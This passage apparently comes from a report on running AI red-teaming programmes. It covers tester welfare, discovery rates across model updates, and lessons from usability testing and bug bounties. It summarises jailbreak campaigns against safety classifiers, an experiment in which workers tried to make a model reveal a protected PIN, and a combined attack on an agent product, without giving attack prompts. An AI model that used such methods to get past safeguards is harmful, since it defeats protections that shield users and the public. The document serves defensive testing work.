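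To protect participants, researchers in the 2026 Korean study turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched them for distress. After the task, participants had a guided breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing, and they could get free counselling for a week.

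Distress nevertheless rose during the task, by about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual changes. Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The study had no comparison group, and the participants were testing for stereotypes about themselves, so the figures may not apply to testers who work on other subjects. The second survey came right after the task, so it can't show how long the distress lasted.

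No study here measured how strain affects discovery. Distressed testers might avoid the worst subjects, stop before a conversation becomes extreme, or quit. If the testers who stay are the ones least bothered by the material, their results could remain steady while the team loses the members most likely to notice certain harms. Protecting testers' health is worthwhile even if it doesn't change how many failures they find.

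### Does exposure change what counts as harmful?

Testers who see harmful text every day might become desensitised and stop reporting milder examples. In signal detection terms, their threshold would rise. Unlike the rise within a session, this one might persist after a break.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the tendency to miss rare targets with the tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become scarce. After a developer fixes a model's worst failures, testers might instead begin to report replies that they would have ignored a month earlier. The number of reported failures would then stay high even though the model had improved.

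The 2020 chatbot study contains a small hint of desensitisation. The log-odds of a reply being judged unsafe rose by 0.01 less per task in the workers' own verdicts than in the later raters'. If the difference is real, workers became slightly less inclined than the raters to call a reply unsafe. Over 19 further tasks, their odds of doing so would fall by about 17% relative to the raters'. But the 0.01 comes from rounded figures, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice as large, and Xu and colleagues did not test it.

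An organiser could easily test directly whether testers' standards change. They could mix the same 50 old outputs into testers' work in the first and sixth weeks, and ask people who had not been testing to judge them at the same times. If only the testers' verdicts changed, exposure to the work would be the likely cause. The organiser could also use the old outputs to correct the failure counts for any change in standards.

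## What happens to a tester's knowledge when the model changes between rounds?

An update can make a tester's best attacks useless, but the tester still knows how the model tends to respond and how its developer tends to fix things. Nobody seems to have measured how much that knowledge helps. Doing so would require comparing returning testers with newcomers on an updated model. In the best available experiment, the success rate fell when researchers kept updating the model and held steady when they left it unchanged. Most other records cover only the latest version and whoever tested it, so a falling rate could mean a stronger model, stale testers or both.

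### Test, fix and retest

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a typical cycle. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, probed prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the institute tested them again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. The cycle now continues after release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and retests.

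A tester's knowledge remains more useful after a narrow fix than after a broad one. For example, annotators exploited the question-answering model's tendency to give short answers by asking for a "full" location or description. If the developer trained the model on those questions, it would stop failing on them, but it might still answer too briefly when the correct answer was a list. The annotators would know to test for this, unlike a newcomer. If the developer fixed the general tendency to answer too briefly, the annotators would lose that advantage.

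Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a broad fix. After government testers got past its classifiers (models that screen conversations for harmful content), Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness, not just one attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden requests in a subject. An attack that a fix only partly blocks may therefore still be a useful starting point.

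Anthropic believes that sustained work gives outside teams "deep system expertise" and helps them find more complex weaknesses. That is plausible, but these teams also received internal documents, the classifiers' scores and versions of the model with protection ranging from none to full. A new team with the same help might have done as well.

Old knowledge can also mislead testers. A tester may waste time on an approach the developer has blocked, or may never retry it after a later update accidentally makes it work again. But a fix can also break a habit, just as many of the water-jar students found the short method only after the long one had failed.

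### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Suppose the developer of the invented model with 100 failure types fixes every type the tester found in the first ten hours and changes nothing else. In hour 11, the tester can expect to encounter 1.02 failure types, all of them new. On the old version, the tester could expect to encounter 4.35, of which 1.02 would be new. The fixes cut the number of failure types encountered in that hour by about three quarters but don't affect the discovery rate, which had already fallen through depletion.

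A falling discovery rate across rounds is therefore no evidence that the fixes worked. A fall in failures per hour is better evidence, but tired testers or testers who keep trying blocked approaches would also produce one. If an update halves the chance of every failure while the testers become twice as good at finding them, the rate stays the same and neither improvement is visible.

Updates can also create failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes acted as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. If discoveries jump straight after an update, the developer may have broken something rather than the testers having improved.

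### Twenty rounds with and without updates

The clearest comparison comes from *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021). Paid online workers tried to fool a model that judged whether a sentence followed from a paragraph. Each worker was randomly assigned one of ten paragraphs, on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They wrote ten sentences about it and saw the model's answer after each one. They earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model, if other people agreed on the right answer.

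One group of 104 workers tried to fool the same model for 20 rounds. A separate group of 121 started with that model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on all the sentences the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and a round took about 24 hours. The share of sentences that fooled the unchanged model stayed roughly constant, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell.

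Because the two groups worked in parallel, something that affected both, such as boredom with the same ten paragraphs, is unlikely to explain the difference. Independent evidence also suggests that the model learned something general from retraining. Experts wrote roughly 1,000 test sentences without trying to fool any particular model. When the researchers trained a different model on the sentences from the updated-model group, its accuracy on the experts' test rose from 69.1% to 85.8%.

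The steady rate against the unchanged model is an average over a changing pool of workers, so it could hide changes in individual workers' success rates. Wallace and colleagues attribute its ups and downs to different workers having different success rates, and they do not report how individuals changed. For example, each worker might fool the model with 20% of sentences on their first day, 30% on their second and 40% on their third, then leave. If each day's pool contained equal numbers of first-, second- and third-day workers, the average would be 30% every day, even though each worker's success rate doubled over the three days. Newcomers could hide a decline among tired workers in the same way.

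Nor does the steady success rate show that workers kept discovering new weaknesses, since they could reuse any trick that fooled the unchanged model.

The sentences testers wrote may show how they respond to updates. In the updated-model group, the grammar became more complex over the rounds, while in the unchanged-model group it stayed about the same. Over the whole project, the updated-model group wrote longer sentences (12.1 words on average, against 10.9) that were less similar to one another. Testers may have tried new approaches once their old tricks stopped working. But the differences could also arise because different people wrote the two sets, and a longer sentence can still use an old trick.

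Real developers should expect a slower fall. The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly, and by the end it had trained on about 700 sentences for each. A developer cannot cover everything people ask a chatbot that thoroughly.

### Failures per person-hour in Llama 2

Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) contains one of the few published rates of failures found per tester-hour. Meta's researchers counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a rule-breaking reply. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining, or from about one every 33 minutes to one every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

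The researchers do not say whether the same people tested every version. More than 350 people took part in the whole programme, including employees, contractors and staff of outside vendors, and each joined a subteam that focused on one type of risk or attack. One insight the researchers credit to testers compares early versions with slightly later ones, so some people had probably seen both. Without knowing how many returned, we can't tell whether the later testers were experienced, stale or new.

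According to Meta, each new version rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier exercises. If testers had only retyped their old successes at the same pace, the rate would have fallen from 1.8 to about 0.18 after a single update. It was still 0.45 after several updates, which suggests that testers kept finding prompts the developers had not yet dealt with. The comparison is rough because the 90% is an average across new versions and retyping a prompt is quicker than inventing one. If returning testers found most of the new prompts, their knowledge may have remained useful after the updates, but newcomers may have found them instead.

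The fall also doesn't show that the model had become robust to attacks nobody had tried, because in the invented example, fixing only the failures already found produced one almost as large.

### One pool of testers, three systems

Giving every version to the same pool of testers makes it much easier to see what a defence contributes. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, did this at OpenAI with 127 remote workers in the United States. The workers tried to make a model disobey an instruction that should have taken priority over theirs, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. Some tasks used GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Others used a version the researchers had retrained to resist such attacks, either alone or with a monitor that checked its answers for violations.

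| System | Tasks | Share of tasks that succeeded | Average attempts per task | Attempts per successful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 36.2% | 33 | 91 |
| Retrained model | 265 | 11.7% | 52 | 448 |
| Retrained model with monitor | 268 | 7.1% | 43 | 607 |

The last column divides the average number of attempts by the share of tasks that succeeded. It shows the gain from retraining more clearly than the success rate does, because people made more attempts against the stronger systems and still succeeded less often. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain. The percentages correspond to about 31 successes without it and 19 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

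The payment scheme helped keep people trying. For each person assigned to a particular system and type of task, Guo and colleagues added $30 to a prize that the successful testers shared. Most prizes came to $510, so a tester who alone succeeded at a task earned far more than one who succeeded at an easy task. Sharing the prize also gave testers a reason to keep their methods to themselves, which makes each result a better measure of what one person could do.

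Each worker was supposed to attack ten combinations of system and task type, which would have made 1,270 tasks. The results cover only 804, so some workers apparently did fewer than ten. The tasks are split almost equally among the three systems, so workers don't seem to have mainly abandoned the hardest one.

The experiment had no successive rounds, and no worker attempted the same type of task twice. So it shows how much harder the defences made the work, but not what happens when someone spends a week learning the original model and then tests the retrained one.

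### Hours per failure in recent models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one. Stale testers are unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference, especially since the institute had six more months to gain experience. But the jailbreak of the older system used a weakness that was already public, and the report does not identify the two systems as versions of the same model. The institute also found that the time needed varied widely between developers and between kinds of request, so these two figures don't establish a trend.

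Times from 2026 are no longer than that, though they concern cyberattacks instead of biology. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was. Citing the GPT-5.6 system card, the security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before that model's launch, some within hours. Penligent also reports that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones after the fixes. If the institute's testers are improving as fast as the safeguards, the time per failure will stay about the same.

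The 2025 cycle between OpenAI and UK AISI is more informative because one organisation tested successive versions. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and its attempts set off many automated warnings. By then it had been testing for months and had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and other inside information that real attackers lack. The safeguards seem to have improved faster than the testers' knowledge of them. However, no fresh team tested the same versions, so some of the added difficulty could have come from the testers running out of ideas.

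Anthropic has published the longest series of comparable figures, from four campaigns in which outside testers tried to get past successive versions of its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| Defence | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
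|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Quick check, then a fuller one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rate falls at almost every step, but the counts are very small. If the production system had been no better than its predecessor, testers would have averaged 1.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about half the time. Even at the rate for the oldest defence, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

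The testing also changed. From the third system on, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, cut the rewards for less general attacks, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones for practice. The paper does not report how many people returned from one campaign to the next. Testers in the third campaign found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the prize programme later found some using automated tools. The campaign's result evidently depended on who was testing as well as on the defence.

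The reported hours are even less comparable. For the oldest defence, the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to develop. The only such attack on its successor took 100 hours. The third system's average of 33 hours covers all five serious failures, none of which produced answers to every question. The one serious failure in the production system took 30 hours.

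Those 30 hours also understate how much testing a developer needs, because they count only the successful tester's time. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours, so an organiser planning a similar round should expect to pay for roughly that much testing per serious failure. This figure is uncertain because it is based on a single find and the researchers estimated the hours from activity logs. It also works out at 114 attempts an hour, so many testers were probably using scripts to send prompts.

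### How long should a round be?

Usability researchers also have to decide when to stop testing and start fixing. In 2002, Michael Medlock and colleagues at Microsoft described one approach, RITE (rapid iterative testing and evaluation), after working on the tutorial for a computer game. The team may change the design after watching a single participant if the cause of a problem is obvious and the fix is quick. If the cause is unclear, they watch more people first. Sessions with later participants show whether the fix worked and whether it caused new problems.

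Short rounds have similar advantages in red teaming. Fixing a failure type stops testers from finding it again. In the invented model, repeats make up 22% of the failure types the tester encounters in the second hour and 57% in the fifth, so a round of about four hours would end just before repeats became the majority. A fix also removes the reward for repeating a familiar attack, so a tester who relied on it has to try others.

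Red teamers who have learned a model may have to relearn part of it after every update, whereas usability participants are usually new to the product and have no knowledge to lose when the design changes. Suppose a red teamer finds one new type of failure an hour for the first three hours with each version and two an hour after that. Ignoring depletion, a four-hour round yields five types, or 1.25 an hour, while a twelve-hour round yields 21, or 1.75 an hour. The best round length depends on whether relearning or depletion lowers the discovery rate more, and nobody has measured the two together.

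Some failures also take time to uncover. In 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. They first thought that the product's other protections made both weaknesses useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the weaknesses with a way of misleading the AI itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. In a very short round, they might have moved on before discovering this. The repair can still be quick after a long investigation. OpenAI fixed this problem within one business day of hearing about it.

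A developer who fixes a failure too soon, after seeing only one example, may also block that example without fixing the underlying weakness. Retraining on a few examples can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and each new version needs its own checks.

Rounds have lasted from a day in the Wallace experiment to about a week between OpenAI's meetings with UK AISI, but no study seems to have compared different lengths. The RITE rule is a reasonable starting point. Developers can fix a faulty setting or an obvious gap in a filter immediately, and wait to retrain until they have several examples of each failure type. Organisers who want to estimate the discovery rate should keep the model unchanged while they do so, because an estimate that mixes versions doesn't describe any single version.

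### Keep the old model and test both versions

If testers find fewer failures after a model changes, the new version may be stronger or the testers' knowledge may be out of date. An organiser can distinguish between these explanations by giving both the old and new versions to returning testers and to newcomers. The Wallace experiment kept an old version running, and the OpenAI experiment gave several versions to one pool of testers, but neither compared newcomers with people who had tested the model in earlier rounds.

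The following invented figures show why all four groups are necessary. In every row, testers found four failures an hour in the first round and one an hour when they returned to test the new version.

| What happened | Newcomers, old version | Newcomers, new version | Returning testers, old version | Returning testers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model became stronger | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
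| The testers became stale | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The model became stronger, and what testers had learned helps only with the old version | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

An ordinary programme records only the figures in the last column, which are the same under all four explanations. The change in newcomers' results between versions shows how much stronger the model has become. Comparing returning testers with newcomers on the old version shows whether experience with the model has helped or harmed the returning testers overall, and the same comparison on the new version shows how much of that effect survived the update. If returning testers found two failures an hour on the new version and newcomers found one, some of the returning testers' knowledge would still be useful.

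The organiser should also count the failure types that are not yet on the team's list. If the update repaired only the failures that testers had reported, newcomers should find unlisted types about equally often in both versions. If they find fewer in the new version, the fixes have probably prevented undiscovered failures too. Testers should be able to log a known failure with one click. Otherwise, the time they spend writing up duplicates will make the old version seem to have fewer unlisted types than it does.

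As in the earlier comparison of fresh and familiar testers, the organiser should choose at random who starts in the first round, and the others could practise on an unrelated model. In the second round, each person would test one randomly chosen version, and neither the testers nor the judges would know which it was. Paying first-round testers to return would minimise self-selection.

The comparison needs roughly 50 failures in one group and 25 in the other to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one group's rate is half the other's. It needs more if testers differ widely in ability. At one serious failure per 1,736 hours, comparing two groups would take about 170,000 tester-hours, so the experiment would have to count milder, more common failures.

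## Is a testing budget better spent on more people or on more hours each?

For ordinary software, a testing budget seems better spent on more people. In an experiment with students, five people who tested for two hours each together found 71% more defects than one person who worked for about ten hours. The advantage shrinks once someone has to read the extra reports. It could disappear if testers need hours to learn the system or if the failures take a long time to produce.

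### What extra people bring and what they cost

If all testers were identical and never changed, then under the discovery formula one person working for ten hours would find as much on average as ten people working for one hour each. Spending the budget on more people therefore makes sense if testers differ from one another or get worse as they go on, while more hours each makes sense if they get better as they go on or if each new person needs a lot of start-up time.

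Suppose half of all testers would never think of the kind of request that triggers a certain failure, and each of the others has a 20% chance of finding it in any hour. The table shows the chance that a team finds the failure under different ways of dividing ten tester-hours. In the last column, each tester spends the first half-hour reading instructions and setting up.

| Team | Chance of finding the failure, no start-up time | Chance with half an hour of start-up each |
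|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 10 hours | 45% | 44% |
| 2 people for 5 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 5 people for 2 hours | 63% | 54% |
| 10 people for 1 hour | 65% | 42% |

A single tester does badly because the organiser has an even chance of picking someone who will never find the failure. Without start-up time, the chance of finding the failure keeps rising as the organiser adds people. When each tester needs start-up time, ten people use up half the budget before they begin testing, and a team of two to five does best. A longer start-up time would favour an even smaller team.

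### Five people for two hours or one for ten

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) compared these approaches using 130 students on a software-testing course at Aalto University in Finland. The students tested the text editor jEdit, in which the researchers had planted extra defects. In the first year, 79 students had two hours in a supervised classroom to test one set of features. The next year, 51 other students tested the same features on their own for as long as they liked, and reported spending 9.87 hours on average. In both years, the number of defects a student found counted for 55% of the exercise grade.

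The students worked alone. The researchers drew groups of them at random 10,000 times and counted how many different defects each group's reports contained. The paper's averages also imply roughly how many duplicate and invalid reports each group would produce. A report is invalid if it is impossible to understand or describes a defect that does not exist.

| Group | Total hours | Different defects | Range in 90% of draws | Duplicates | Invalid reports |
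|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 student, no time limit | 9.87 | 11.3 | 4–18 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 1 student, two hours | 2 | 7.6 | 4–11 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 students, two hours each | 4 | 12.1 | 8–17 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 students, two hours each | 10 | 19.3 | 15–24 | 18.6 | 8.5 |

Two students with two hours each found slightly more defects than one student with no time limit, in 59% less time. They were also a safer choice, since an unlucky pair found eight defects and an unlucky unrestricted student found four. The advantage of short sessions shrinks as the budget grows. Ten students with two hours each found 52% more defects than two unrestricted students, and fifty found 33% more than ten unrestricted students.

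The experiment does not show why the short sessions did so well. The two-hour students worked under a deadline and also stopped before they could get very tired, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of time pressure and freshness. The unrestricted students may have rested, since they could spread their ten hours as they wished. They may also have kept testing long after it was worthwhile, because extra hours could raise their grade but never lower it. The two groups came from different years, and students in the second year reported their own hours. The two-hour students also tested another set of features in a separate session, which may have given them useful practice.

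Depletion could explain much of the result even if deadlines and fatigue had no effect. If the unrestricted students started at the same pace as the others, they found about 7.6 defects in the first two hours and fewer than four in the next eight, or about one every two hours. The fifth two-hour student still added 1.9 defects to the group's list, or about one an hour.

An earlier study suggests that the deadline may have mattered too. Biffl and Halling, whose results Mäntylä and Itkonen summarise, had people look for defects in a requirements document with no time limit and counted what they had found after two, four and six hours. Dividing the same total hours among more readers made almost no difference. With four hours in total, one reader found 18% of the defects and two readers, working two hours each, found 16%. With six hours, one reader found 21% and three readers found 22.5%. Mäntylä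 and Itkonen argue that the comparison is unfair because nobody in that study had to hurry, but reading a document also differs from testing a program.

In Biffl and Halling's data, it was slightly better to keep the first reader for four hours than to bring in someone new after two, but better to bring in someone new than to keep the first reader for six. The first reader found 9% of the defects in the first two hours, another 9% in the next two and only 3% in the last two. A second reader's first two hours added seven percentage points to the first reader's list, and a third reader's added 6.5. Organisers of red teaming could make the same comparison if they kept a time-stamped record of every find.

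To separate the effects of deadlines and rest, researchers could randomly assign testers to three groups. One would test for ten hours with few breaks, another would do five two-hour sessions on different days, and a third would do a single two-hour session with a strict deadline. Comparing the third group with the first two hours of the ten-hour group would show the effect of the deadline. The five-day group would show how much of the ten-hour group's later decline rest can prevent.

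Much of the benefit of a team seems to come from having another person. In an experiment by Wood and colleagues, which Mäntylä and Itkonen also describe, one tester found an average of 56.5% of the defects in a small program. Two testers using the same technique found 72.1%, and two using different techniques found 74.8%. Adding the second person helped far more than varying the technique. Across 13 sets of data from software testing, document review and usability evaluation, a second person raised the number of problems found by 25% to 78%, or about 50% on average.

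### The cost of reading the reports

A fair comparison has to include the time spent checking reports. In the jEdit experiment, five two-hour students would submit about 46 reports, of which 42% describe new defects, 40% are duplicates and 18% are invalid. One unrestricted student would submit about 15 reports, 27% of them invalid. If checking a report takes ten minutes, the five students' work takes 17.7 hours including checking and yields 1.09 defects per hour. The unrestricted student's work takes 12.4 hours and yields 0.91 defects per hour. Including checking time therefore reduces the five students' advantage from 71% to about 20%, and the advantage would disappear if each report took about 20 minutes to check.

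Judging an AI failure can be slow, because a judge may have to repeat a request several times, look up whether a medical claim is true, and decide whether the failure belongs to a known type. If an organiser doubles the number of testers without adding judges, the extra failures they report may just wait in a queue.

Mäntylä and Itkonen chose the best group size using the F-score, which gives equal weight to the share of all known defects that a group finds and the share of its reports that are useful. For the features in the table, the best number of students working two hours each was 17 when duplicates carried no penalty and five when a duplicate was as bad as an invalid report. For students without a time limit, the best numbers were seven and three. No version of the calculation favoured a single tester. But the F-score leaves out both money and the harm a missed defect could do, and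 a developer who fears one catastrophic failure might gladly read a hundred duplicates to find it.

Duplicate reports also have some value. They confirm that a failure is repeatable, suggest how often users will run into it, and may contain details that the first report left out. Organisers also need them to estimate how many new failures further testing would find. The cheapest way to collect them is to let testers log known failures with one click. Tools that group similar reports would also help, provided someone checks that they don't merge different failures.

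### What bug bounties add

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outside researchers for security flaws they find in its software. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed the rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many companies. Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded finds.

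Doubling the crowd in one programme would not necessarily more than double its finds. A large company with a complicated website and generous rewards attracts more researchers and probably has more flaws for them to find. Older programmes have also had more time to attract researchers and accumulate finds. Within a single programme, each new researcher should find fewer flaws than the last because fewer remain, unless newcomers bring skills the others lack.

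Maillart and colleagues think that newcomers bring such skills, and that each researcher soon runs out of flaws their own way of thinking can uncover. As evidence, they report that a researcher's chance of reaching a *k*th find in one programme falls as *k*^−1.85, so for every 100 researchers who find one flaw, about 28 would find a second and one or two would find a tenth. Rewards rise with each find, but too slowly to make up for the falling chance of another.

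For the people who stay, however, the same formula implies that the chance of finding another flaw rises with the number already found. Of those who find one flaw, 28% find another, and of those who find ten, about 84% find an eleventh. Self-selection would produce this pattern. The 72% who stopped at one flaw may have run out of ideas, or may have looked once, collected the money and moved on. Nobody recorded how many hours they worked, so these data cannot show that an individual's discovery rate fell.

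Researchers had good reason to move on to other programmes. Across all programmes, the chance of reaching a *k*th find falls only as *k*^−1.05, so about nine in 100 researchers would reach a tenth find. New programmes also draw people away from old ones. Each additional programme that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme, after adjusting for the existing programme's age, popularity and average reward. In a typical programme, researchers made about 40% as many finds in the tenth week as in the first. Some of that decline must be due to researchers leaving, so it overstates how fast the flaws ran out.

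The bounty data support opening AI red teaming to many people, at least at the start. They do not show that ten newcomers would find more failures than one veteran would in the same number of hours.

### Are five people enough?

Usability researchers have argued for decades about the rule that five users are enough for a test. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000), Jakob Nielsen calculated that five users find about 85% of the problems in a design (1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84), using the average detection rate of 31% per user from his earlier work with Landauer. He therefore recommended that a designer with money for 15 users run three tests of five and improve the design after each one. He advised against testing one user at a time because each test has a fixed start-up cost and a single person may behave oddly.

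People often remember Nielsen's advice to test with five users but forget that he recommended running three such tests. He also limited the rule to users who are similar and use the product in similar ways. For a website with two very different groups of users, he recommended testing three or four people from each. A chatbot that answers questions about law, medicine and computer code in dozens of languages has many more than two groups of users.

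A particular group of five may do much worse than average, even when the predicted average is right. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. According to Fox (2015), they were testing a system for filling in weekly time sheets, and groups of five found 85% of the problems on average, as Nielsen predicted. The best group of five found 99% and the worst found 55%. With ten users, the worst group found 80%, and with twenty it found 95%. An organiser who runs one test with five people can't tell which kind of group they have. These percentages count only the problems that the 60 users found between them, so the true shares could be lower.

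A column in SIGCHI Bulletin (2001) reports that Jared Spool and colleagues tested a website with 18 users and found fewer than half of its predicted problems. The column suggests that the tasks may explain the difference from traditional usability tests, which gave people well-defined ones. Red teaming with open instructions is probably more like Spool's test than a test of a time-sheet system, where people have one main thing to do, because two red teamers may spend the whole session on unrelated subjects.

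Some problems are much easier to find than others, so no fixed number of testers will find the same share of them in every product. Suppose five testers each spend an hour on the invented model with 100 failure types. They can expect to find 83% of the ten easy types, 23% of the twenty middling ones and 2.5% of the seventy hard ones, or 15% of all types. An 80% chance of finding a particular easy type requires five tester-hours, compared with 32 for a particular middling type and 322 for a particular hard one.

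MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives a more accurate version of the rule. Five users find about 85% of the problems that affect more than a third of users, and only a few of the rest. That may be good enough for a shopping website, where a problem that affects one customer in 200 does little harm. The rule is a poor guide to testing an AI model with millions of users, especially if the rare failures are dangerous. Organisers also can't assume that the worst problems turn up first. Nielsen and Landauer cite one study in which severe problems were much easier to find than minor ones, and another in which they were only slightly easier.

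People disagree about the numbers partly because they are asking different questions. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that the benefit per dollar was highest with four evaluations, but that each further evaluation was worth its cost up to the sixteenth. Someone who can choose among many projects might therefore stop at four and spend the rest elsewhere, while someone responsible for a single product has reason to continue to sixteen. The last worthwhile evaluation was the seventh to ninth for small projects and the twentieth or twenty-first for very large ones. These figures depend on the cost of an undiscovered problem, which is much harder to estimate for an AI model than for an office program.

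### Different people see different problems in the same session

More testers find more failures partly because they try different things. But people also notice different problems when they look at the same material. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped usability tests. Together, the evaluators listed 93 problems. Only 20% appeared on all four lists, while 46% appeared on just one. Each evaluator also picked the ten most severe problems, and no problem appeared on all four top-ten lists.

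Evaluators who use the same method on the same system can find different problems, which is called the evaluator effect. In a review of 11 studies, *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen found it among experts as well as novices, and for both trivial and severe problems. Average agreement between two such evaluators, measured as the number of problems both found divided by the number either found, ranged from 5% to 65%. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute the effect partly to vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Their simplest advice is to use several evaluators.

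Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 such figures and found a median agreement of 27%. In the nine cases where evaluators had watched the same participants, the median was 59%. If two people's lists are equally long, the second person adds 57% to what the first one found when agreement is 27%, and 26% when it is 59%. Having a second person look at the same sessions might therefore bring almost half the benefit of having them run their own. This is only a rough guide, since the two medians come from different studies. Most of the studies also did not report the rule for deciding when two descriptions referred to the same problem, and a stricter rule would have lowered the agreement.

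This suggests a cheaper way to add people to red teaming. Reading a transcript usually takes less time than producing it, so an organiser could have a second person read some of the first tester's transcripts before paying for another full session. A second reader would help most with subtle failures, such as slightly wrong medical advice, and would add almost nothing when the test is whether the model reveals a password.

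### Should testers share what they find?

The students in the jEdit experiment worked separately, as did most of the usability evaluators. Mäntylä and Itkonen point out that a coordinated group might do better, because people who know what others have found can avoid repeating it. They also cite the opposing argument in James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, that people who communicate start to think alike and lose the variety that made the group useful. Mäntylä and Itkonen tested neither idea.

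Sharing a list of known defects could save testers a lot of time. By the tenth tester in their experiment, a new person found about one new defect and five to ten duplicates. A shared list might have let that person skip the known defects and spend some of the time finding others. But sharing a list of successful attacks, like training testers, can leave everyone using the same few tricks. Working closely together also takes time, as it did for the annotators who worked in pairs.

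A sensible compromise is to keep testers apart until the organiser can use their separate reports to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. The organiser could then publish a list of known failure types, without the methods that produced them, and send each tester to an area few people have tested. Attacks that seem close to working are an exception, because another tester may know how to complete them.

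### When to stop a crowd test

Companies that test software with online crowds often close a test after a fixed number of days or participants. *Crowdtesting* (2018) examined 218 such tests on a large Chinese platform, which produced 46,434 reports. The average test received 213 reports that revealed only 26 different bugs. Managers told the researchers that they were guessing at the limits, so they set them generously.

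The researchers compared eight rules for closing a test early. Five of them estimated the total number of bugs from the overlap between reports, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and recapturing its members. The best was the simplest rule, which closed the test after a certain number of reports in a row had revealed nothing new. Under this rule, the median test would have found 91% of the bugs that people eventually reported and cost 49% less.

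This rule works even though the time since the last find was a poor guide to the discovery rate in Böhme's fuzzer. A long run of reports contains more information than the time since a single find, and most of these tests had continued well after new bugs stopped arriving. In 113 of the 218 tests, no more bugs appeared after the first run of 20 reports with nothing new, and in another 86, only a few did. In the remaining 19 (8.7%), the count rose sharply again, and stopping at that point would have missed a large share of the bugs.

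A run of reports with no new failure type can occur by chance. If one report in 20 still reveals a new type on average, the probability that the next 20 reveal none is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability that the next 60 reveal none is only about 5%, so a longer run is stronger evidence that the discovery rate has fallen, but it costs more to collect.

A crowd of testers may also run out of ideas while many failures remain undiscovered. Before closing a test, an organiser could bring in a few people with different backgrounds, or assign an area that nobody has tried. If new types of failure quickly appear, the original testers had run out of ideas. If none appear, there is better reason to stop. The organiser should also check how serious the latest failures are, because missing 9% of the bugs matters little if they are spelling mistakes, but a great deal if one of them helps someone build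 a weapon.

### When to choose short sessions and when to choose long ones

Many short sessions make sense when people can start quickly, when a failure takes minutes to produce, and when judges can check reports quickly. They suit a chatbot that answers the public, since testers from different places and professions will think of different questions. They also help when an organiser can't tell in advance who will be good at the work, because the members of a large group are less likely to all share the same blind spot.

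Long sessions are necessary when a failure takes a long time to reach. If an attack needs six hours of continuous work, no number of separate two-hour sessions will produce it. The 30-hour attack on Anthropic's production system and the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent both took time to develop. Testers can sometimes pass unfinished work to one another, but this adds start-up time because the next person has to understand the work before continuing.

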